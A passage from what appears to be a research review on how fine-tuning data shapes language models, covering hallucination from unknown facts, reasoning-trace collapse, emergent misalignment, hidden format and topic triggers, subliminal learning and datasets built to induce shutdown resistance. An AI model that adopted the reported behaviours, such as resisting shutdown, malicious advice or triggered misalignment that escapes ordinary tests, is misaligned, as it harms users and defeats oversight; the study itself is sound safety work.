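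The tests also score only final answers, so they can miss damage to the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues warn that training on imperfect traces may make models more likely to produce convincing but flawed outputs, and they recommend safeguards in high-risk fields. The share of correct steps is a poor measure of quality for safety-relevant advice. A reply might explain a medicine accurately for ten sentences and then recommend ten times the safe dose, and the patient would act on that dose even though nearly all of the reply was correct.

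## Can correct examples do harm?

A training set with no wrong answers may still teach a model to guess if it includes answers the model doesn't know, like the obscure poet's birthplace.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They first had to find out which answers their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They put each question into ten prompts, each with four different solved examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples per prompt. These 170 answers sorted the facts into four groups:

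- highly known, if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts;
- maybe known, if it was right with some of them;
- weakly known, if it was never right but a random sample sometimes was;
- unknown, if none of the 170 answers was right.

About 36% of the facts were labeled unknown. The label seems reliable, because even after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

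Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. No test fact appeared in training, so a fall in test accuracy meant that the model had become worse at using what it already knew. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after five to ten epochs, it had learned few of them, and leaving them out of the training set made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and they had done clear damage. A simple formula fits the results well:

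$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half would lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points between early stopping and 50 epochs, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

At the best stopping point, a model trained only on "maybe known" facts scored 43.6%, while one trained only on highly known facts, which look like the safest examples, scored 40.5%. A filter that keeps only highly known facts therefore removes useful examples.

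### Fifteen points lost to accurate data

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with a cleaner measure of damage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. Test accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained the model on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy ended 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

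One explanation is that the model learns to guess. Gekhman and colleagues favour it because training on unknown locations also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. Another is that the new facts overwrite old ones. To compare the two, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After training on a million new facts, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. In a test with 10,000 facts of each kind, the drop for names that were partly code was in between.

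They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a vector $k$ and each answer a vector $u$. Learning that a new subject has answer $a$ changes the logit of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\ k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. As in Ren's formula for a single training step, the effect is a gap multiplied by a similarity. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan, because the model represents the two names in similar ways. A random code has little in common with Milan, so Milan's answer hardly changes.

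This is good evidence for overwriting, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model could learn to guess only about names that look like real places, which would also explain why the codes are harmless.

### What the remedies cost

If the new facts don't matter, a developer can simply avoid learning them. If they are the point of training, most remedies are expensive. Kaplan and colleagues compared several on the same mixture of known and new facts:

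| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts. In the two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues had to train only a single matrix within each attention layer to get the same protection for old facts. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for old facts. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44% of the new ones.

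**Dropping unknown facts** gives the best protection but, by design, teaches nothing new. It is also harder to do with ordinary instruction data, where one response may mix known and unknown claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) split 3,468 responses into separate claims and had a stronger model write five questions about each one. They kept a claim if the base model, Qwen3-4B, recalled it on at least two of the questions and contradicted it on no more than two. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The stronger model then rewrote each response without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

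The test was to write biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% with the original data to 56% with the rewritten data. However, the model trained on the rewritten data refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4 with the original data, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. The biographies it did write averaged about ten supported claims, the same as before, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. This comparison slightly favors the rewritten data, since the people the model still wrote about were probably better known. Some refusals were clearly mistaken. On an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them for creative writing.

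Partial filtering may not help much. In a controlled comparison, Becker and colleagues varied the share of factual claims in the training responses that were known. The share of supported claims in biographies was 39.1% when none of the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 51.8% when all were. The comparison isn't perfect, because the all-known responses also contained more claims on average.

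Early stopping doesn't require sorting the facts, but it works only because training ends before the model learns the new ones. A developer who wants the model to learn those facts would have to train past the point where the damage starts. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that different tasks in a mixture may have different best stopping points.

They also tried replacing the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, and wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. That is a worthwhile tradeoff for a medical assistant, for example, but the model again learns none of the new facts.

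In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduce KnownPatch, a method that **adds known facts at the end** of fine-tuning. They invented 3,000 people, taught a model about 2,000 of them in extra pretraining, and then fine-tuned it on questions about the rest. When questions about known people made up the last 20% of the fine-tuning data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Even 5% worked much better than shuffling the same questions in among the others. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact that the final questions didn't cover, so the benefit didn't come only from repeating particular answers.

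The tests of KnownPatch cover old facts, so it is unclear how many new facts the model retains after the final batch. Without the patch, it had learned only about half of the new facts after three epochs. Old data also may not undo the damage completely. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on new invented people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it knew about the old people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old data throughout reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse.

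The two papers also differ on the cause. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the model's attention to the name in the question falls, and think that known facts restore this attention. But when they added a penalty to keep the attention layers' outputs stable, accuracy on real-world questions improved even though attention to the names fell further. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed very stable during forgetting, and reproduced the main pattern in a network without attention. Kaplan and colleagues saw the full amount of forgetting when they froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Overwritten memories in the feed-forward layers therefore seem the more likely cause, though KnownPatch could work for some other reason.

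**Self-distillation** is the only remedy in the table that keeps most of both. Kaplan and colleagues train for one epoch on known facts, save a frozen copy of the model, and then train on everything with an extra penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. At each token the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(y) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q_\tau \,\|\, p_\tau\right)$$

where $p$ is the current model's distribution, $q$ is the frozen copy's, and the temperature $\tau$ makes both sharper or flatter before the comparison.

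The model can still learn new facts under this penalty, even though the frozen copy gives them low probability. With $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both set to 1, the gradient on a logit is $(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v=y]) + (p_v - q_v)$, which is zero when $p$ lies halfway between the training target and the copy's prediction. If the copy gives the new answer a probability of 0.01, training settles at about 0.505. The new answer is then the most likely one, but nearly half of the probability stays on the old answers, which a test of only the top answer would not detect. The experiments used a lower temperature, which moves the balance somewhat further towards the new answer. Training also requires running the frozen copy alongside the model, and a stronger penalty makes new facts slower to learn.

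The method also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where the facts are scattered through ordinary responses. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% after self-distillation. On 200 instructions, a judge model chose the two models' responses about equally often, so self-distillation doesn't seem to have made the model a worse assistant.

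### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

A correct answer can also do harm by leaving out the reasoning. Reasoning models put their reasoning between two markers, but most instruction datasets contain only answers. The software that prepares the data has to either put an empty reasoning block before each answer or omit the block. Both options train the model to skip its reasoning, on tokens it would rarely have written itself, which is an extreme case of poor response fit.

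Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models for three epochs on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. They then counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace. These are the rates with whichever of the two formats did more damage:

| Model | Chemistry | Grade-school mathematics |
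|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0% | 58% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | about 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 59% | 45% |

Qwen and Nemotron kept improving in chemistry, to between 50% and 57%, after their traces had disappeared, so a developer who checked only those scores would have noticed nothing wrong. The harm appeared in mathematics, where Qwen's accuracy ended at 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it still reasoned, so it got only about half of the other questions right. Some of those may have been harder, but the model had evidently not forgotten how to do mathematics.

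The format had a large effect, and the model's default was often the worse choice. Llama kept its trace in 71% of chemistry answers when the format included an empty block and in none when it didn't. Qwen did better on mathematics without a block, although its software inserts an empty one by default.

The simplest remedy is to keep the empty block in the data but mask it, as developers usually do with the prompt, so that the model isn't trained to produce empty traces. Masking preserved nearly all of Qwen's and Nemotron's mathematics traces, and many more of their chemistry traces than ordinary fine-tuning did. But it may slow learning of the new task. Qwen's best chemistry score was 44% to 47% with masking and 55% when Twist and colleagues instead added traces written by GPT-5-mini. The added traces also kept Llama's reasoning almost fully intact, but they made Olmo worse, with complete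 traces in only 22% of its mathematics answers. No remedy worked for all four models, and each test used only 256 questions per model. A complete trace may also be unsound, or may not be the real basis for the answer.

### Selection that helps now and hurts later

Developers often fine-tune a model in stages, perhaps on general instructions, then mathematics, then code. A selection method could pick accurate examples that raise the score at one stage and leave the model harder to train at the next. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that this happens with several common methods. (This is not the Yang who studied noisy labels in reinforcement learning.)

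They use the same kind of one-step approximation as LESS to show that two selected sets can lower the current loss equally but change the next task's loss by different amounts. This can happen because the current task doesn't limit weight changes in directions that matter only for later tasks. The calculation doesn't show that any particular method chooses the worse set.

For that, Yang and colleagues report results from selecting 25% of the data at each stage:

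| Selection | Current score | Early learning on the next task | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| Largest gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Diverse examples | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 |

If these numbers are right, the methods that look best now are the worst in the long run. But the paper gives little reason to trust them, because it describes the experiment too vaguely for anyone to repeat. It identifies the model only as an "8B-class open LLM", lists "candidate" datasets without saying which ones it used, and describes in an appendix what the "intended implementation" does. The pattern is still a hypothesis, though a plausible one, since high-loss selection covers a pool poorly.

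The proposed test is still useful, and a developer who plans further training could run it with a modest amount of compute. The developer would train one copy of the model on the selected data and another on a random subset of the same size, then give both the same short training run on the next task and compare how quickly they learn it and how much they forget.

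## How do a few bad examples change behaviour on other topics?

Bad training data can change a model's answers on subjects that the data never mentions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. In each example, a user asks for ordinary Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

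### The same code with an innocent explanation

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiment. One pairs the same requests with secure code, to check whether any training on code would have this effect. The other keeps the insecure responses word for word, but the user asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. In the original tests, neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned.

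The teaching control is informative because both datasets train the model on the same response tokens and differ only in their prompts. Betley and colleagues suggest that a well-meaning assistant could write flawed code for a teacher, whereas secretly giving it to someone who didn't ask for it implies bad intentions. Another, simpler factor may be that a request for insecure code already makes such code more probable, so training has less to change.

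Later tests showed that this control can also cause some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and then put ordinary questions inside a note about preparing class materials. About 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

The size of the original effect depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

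### A persona the model already had

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice causes even more broad misalignment than training on bad code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set made it broadly misaligned. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

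Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This second network breaks down the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into a few active features from a large set (here 2.1 million). The researchers found the features that became more active after training, then added or subtracted each one while the model was writing. The one that had the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

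Their explanation is that the model learned many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Making a malicious character more active lowers the training loss because it raises the probability of bad car advice, but it also makes malicious answers about other topics, such as banks, more likely. As with systematic labelling errors, the gradients reinforce whatever the examples share, which here could be the malicious character.

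Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a similar shared component in several kinds of narrowly trained model. They measured how training had changed the activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they amplified that change, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks. They think that when every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by keeping that theme active all the time.

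Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations. After training, the closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to be evil, distance made no difference. They therefore argue that the malicious behaviour spreads outward from the training data, as the effects of any other training do, and that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to a different character.

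The correlation probably overstates how easy prediction is, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the model layer that performed best. But they also have experimental evidence that the form of the data matters. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, changed the misalignment rate considerably, and the code versions had on average about half the effect of the advice versions.

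Their results are easier to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding of several features that different datasets activated to different degrees. A single evil persona that takes over everywhere is hard to reconcile with these results. Training could instead strengthen an existing persona and also tie it to prompts like those in the data.

### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect responses in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were incorrect, and it was mild. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, when the model still passed every behavioural test, so it could be a useful early warning of misalignment.

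Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with the same model and the same number of examples. Their abstract warns that 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field the model is trained on. Their results section calls the effect of the same amounts insignificant, and their tables mostly support the results section. For financial questions, with obviously wrong training answers, the tables give:

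| Incorrect training data | Poor or dangerous financial answers | Malicious answers on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 75% | 57% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 84% | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause than incorrect data for one result that seems to support the abstract. Judges rated 89 of the original GPT-4o's financial answers "excellent", but only 16 after training with 10% incorrect data and 17 with 50%. If the errors had caused the drop, more errors should have made it worse. The ratings may have fallen because the new responses were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. Ouyang and colleagues can't check this, because they used the original GPT-4o as the baseline and never trained a model on only correct data.

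### Harmless data can hide the effect

In practice, a few bad examples usually end up in a large set of good ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The mixing seemed to prevent misalignment, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

Then they asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in the answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but their format now resembled the bad examples. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Some misalignment remained with just 5% insecure code.

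The trigger for misaligned answers can be a specific topic. In another of their datasets, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o responded normally to messages like "Hey I feel bored" if the user mentioned a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned if the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The choice of harmless data seems to matter as much as the amount. The following runs all used GPT-4o:

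| Bad data | Mixed with | Test questions | Lowest share of bad data with clear misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Correct health advice | Ordinary | 25% |
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | Secure code | Ordinary | 75% |
| Wrong financial advice (Ouyang and colleagues) | Correct financial advice | Ordinary | 75% |
| Insecure code (Ouyang and colleagues) | Correct code | Ordinary | None up to 90% |
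| Insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Helpful chat | Ordinary | None up to 90% |
| Insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Helpful chat | In a code-like format | 20% or lower |

When secure and insecure code follow the same kind of request, the prompt doesn't indicate which to write. But if all the good examples are chat and all the bad ones are code, the model can fit both by behaving well in conversation and badly on anything that looks like a coding task. Ordinary test questions are conversational, so they don't reveal the damage. Minder and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this, since a theme that is always active raises the loss once the data includes other subjects. In their models trained on false facts, adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly weakened the visible traces, though in one model it also weakened the false facts.

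### Stopping before the behaviour spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is by training 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned both times. Three others did once. The effect tended to be larger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

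They also saved copies of the models during training. In seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill before their answers on other topics became measurably worse. In five of the seven, a developer could have stopped training before this happened and kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI doesn't provide such copies for GPT-4o, but cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss of skill.

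Misalignment was much harder to prevent when models were trained on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, typically before they had learned 40% of the task, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of the skill. Part of the reason is that the misalignment test includes questions about human safety, so a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will do badly on it even if the behaviour hasn't spread to unrelated topics.

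Even for code, "safe" means only that Schreiber and Goldstein found no statistically significant difference. Under adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. Early stopping may therefore leave some misalignment that certain prompts can reveal, as mixing in chat data does.

Short training may also partly explain why only two of the 12 models became misaligned. Each model received 43 updates at batch size 128, whereas one epoch over 6,000 examples at batch size 4, the setting Dubiński and colleagues used, takes 1,500 updates. The learning rates differ, so the update counts aren't directly comparable, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually grows as the training loss falls. Some of the other ten models might also have become misaligned with more training.

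### Why there is no safe percentage

A percentage doesn't show how many bad examples there are. If 1% of a million examples are bad, the model trains on 10,000 bad examples, more than in the original insecure-code experiment. The good examples will counteract some of their effect, but perhaps only on prompts similar to those in the good examples.

A very small share of bad examples can change a model's behaviour on other topics if those examples have a recognisable format. Dubiński and colleagues reused a dataset with 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless-looking personal questions, such as one about a favourite composer, answered as Adolf Hitler might have answered them. The 90 answers, 2.9% of the data, share an unusual layout. The trained model called itself ChatGPT without that layout, but said its name was Hitler 31% of the time with it. A filter that checked each answer for harmful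 content would probably keep all 90.

Models also differ a great deal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They express each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model deceives users in 20% of answers before training and 60% after, $\Delta$ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Average $\Delta$ ranged from 0.57 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Ministral model also lost some general ability, which could account for part of its score. Qwen's near-zero result may be due to LoRA, which was applied to only some of the layers that pass information between tokens in that model.

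Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. The correlation Schreiber and Goldstein found came mostly from models above 200 billion, so the two results may not conflict.

Their results also show how much a threshold depends on the test. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight original questions, but had moved 18% of the way towards the worst possible score on the discrimination test. The judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned can also change the rate.

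More bad data doesn't always produce worse answers. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish under the code-like format, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the fine-tuning data and then fell. Extra training runs confirmed the pattern. The content of the bad examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some cause far more misalignment than others.

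A developer who suspects part of a dataset would do better to test the trained model on prompts that resemble that part in subject and format than to rely on the percentage of bad examples. Any problem this reveals may be fixable, because small amounts of good data can reverse much of the effect. Correcting bad examples also seems to work better than deleting them (Epifano, 2026, *Correct, Don't Delete*).

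### When the data looks harmless

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. In the best-known example, a teacher model that favours cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model.

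A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and a small change $\delta$ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

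$$\delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. With a different base model, the derivatives differ and this guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only a small step and doesn't prove that the student will acquire any particular trait. In practice the effect can be fragile, and Minder and colleagues could find only one open model that had reliably learned its intended preference this way.

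Other harmless-looking datasets have side effects that don't depend on a shared base model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce searched for many such datasets automatically. (This is not the Ye behind LIMO.) They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, recommending drunk driving and acting distressed, and looked for datasets of about 150 examples each that would produce them. In one method, a language model repeatedly edits a description of a dataset, and the search keeps the descriptions whose data produces the behaviour, looks natural and gives a judge model few clues about the effect. Other methods, some using subliminal learning, rewrite or filter existing data.

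The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets, of which 6,575 passed a second judge's check. One of these contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose a likely side effect of each from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time, because most datasets cause several of the listed behaviours. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time, though many of its correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused.

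The number 6,575 is probably somewhat too high. The second judge scored the same answers as the first, so a dataset that passed because of a lucky sample could pass again. Some effects also disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training, and the effects are often weak. But 72% of the datasets also raised the rate of the behaviour in all five other models the researchers tried, from two model families, which chance can't explain. Of the most surprising datasets, 53% did so in all five.

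This problem has already occurred outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset that Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills, and that turned out after release to have made the model less honest.

### Forecasting how far a behaviour will spread

If developers know which behaviour to look for, they can estimate its spread fairly well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one subject, and measured how often they also gave it on others. They repeated this with sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed nearly the same curve across models and training settings:

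$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the rates of bad answers on the trained subject and on the other subject. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If $\alpha$ is −2 and $\beta$ is 0.8, a model that gives bad answers to 50% of medical questions would also give them to about 2% of questions about home repairs. At 90% on medicine, the rate for repairs would be 16%, and at 99% it would be 44%.

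To test the forecasts, Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out when fitting the curve, then predicted that model's results. The median $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank mostly moved a model along the same curve, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned about the original subject. Early stopping can still work, as Schreiber and Goldstein found, because the curve is steep at the top. In the invented example, stopping at 90% instead of 99% would cut the spread from 44% to 16%, and the model would still have learned most of the behaviour.

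Training only the last three layers changed the curve itself for unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs. The slope $\beta$ was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. But sycophancy spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers were trained.

To use the curve, a developer must already have measured both rates in other models. They can't use it to discover that fine-tuning on a set of everyday questions will make a model apologise too much, because nobody would have thought to measure that.

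## Can the examples behind an unwanted behaviour be found and removed?

If a model picks up an unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, a developer may suspect some of the training examples. The developer can score each example by how much it seems to contribute to the behaviour, remove the highest scorers and retrain from the same starting point. The random baseline is a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. This comparison is needed because training on less data usually changes a model less, whichever examples are missing.

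SFT data is a natural place to look for the source of an unwanted behaviour. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this claim to other companies' models.

### Bad examples from a known source

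Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, first mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, so they knew which examples should be removed. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained each time.

One method was the influence function with the EK-FAC approximation. A second compared the change fine-tuning made to the model's activations on each training example with the change it made on questions that bring out the behaviour. The third was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Rosser and Lee trained the probe to distinguish responses that strongly show the behaviour from responses that show its opposite, then ran it on every training example. For the fourth, they had a Gemini model judge how likely each example was to encourage the behaviour.

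| Method of choosing what to remove | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 163 | 0% |
| Known source | 0 | 0% |

So the test can succeed, and the judge did almost as well as someone who knew where each example came from. But this was an easy case. The bad examples were all about finance, so a filter that only recognised the subject would have done well. After the probe's filtering, 24% of the remaining examples were bad advice, and Dubiński and colleagues found that smaller shares of insecure code can leave a model misaligned in ways that ordinary test questions like these don't reveal.

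The influence function removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Differences between training runs or among the bad examples could explain this.

### Some bad advice does more damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested how much bad examples differ in their effect on a model. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, with no good advice mixed in, and about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to nearly 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs, so luck is a less likely explanation than in most such experiments. The results were nearly the same when they repeated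 some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant.

Removing the 1,180 worst examples lowered the misalignment rate by only five points, probably because very few examples are enough to misalign the model. Training on a random 5% of the set (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, and the filtered set still had 4,720 examples. Even the 5% with the lowest influence scores produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with up to 60% for the most damaging 5%.

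The influence scores partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20% of examples, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full set. Some of the difference in broad misalignment may therefore come from the model learning less overall.

It is hard to tell in advance which examples will do damage. Paulo and colleagues also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, but removing the 20% it rated most harmful had no clear effect. A judge model's ratings of properties such as wrongness and overconfidence were only moderately related to influence. Influence scores also transfer poorly between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other subjects it was sometimes negative. Two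 runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and better than the influence function. Yet filtering by influence changed misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. In Rosser and Lee's test, by contrast, the judge did far better than the influence function. The results may differ because Paulo and colleagues calculated influence on the judge's scores for several answers to each question, so that bad answers counted against good ones. This should cancel out features that all the answers share, such as being advice or in English.

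### Scoring for a concept

An influence score measures the effect of a training example on particular answers, and may favour examples that merely share their wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure the effect on a concept instead. They start with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the activation on a test input $x$, the amount of the trait is

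$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

They then estimate how each training example would change $f_v$, using the same gradients and curvature as an ordinary influence function. If one ignores the curvature and the details of how weights affect activations, the score simplifies to roughly

$$v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

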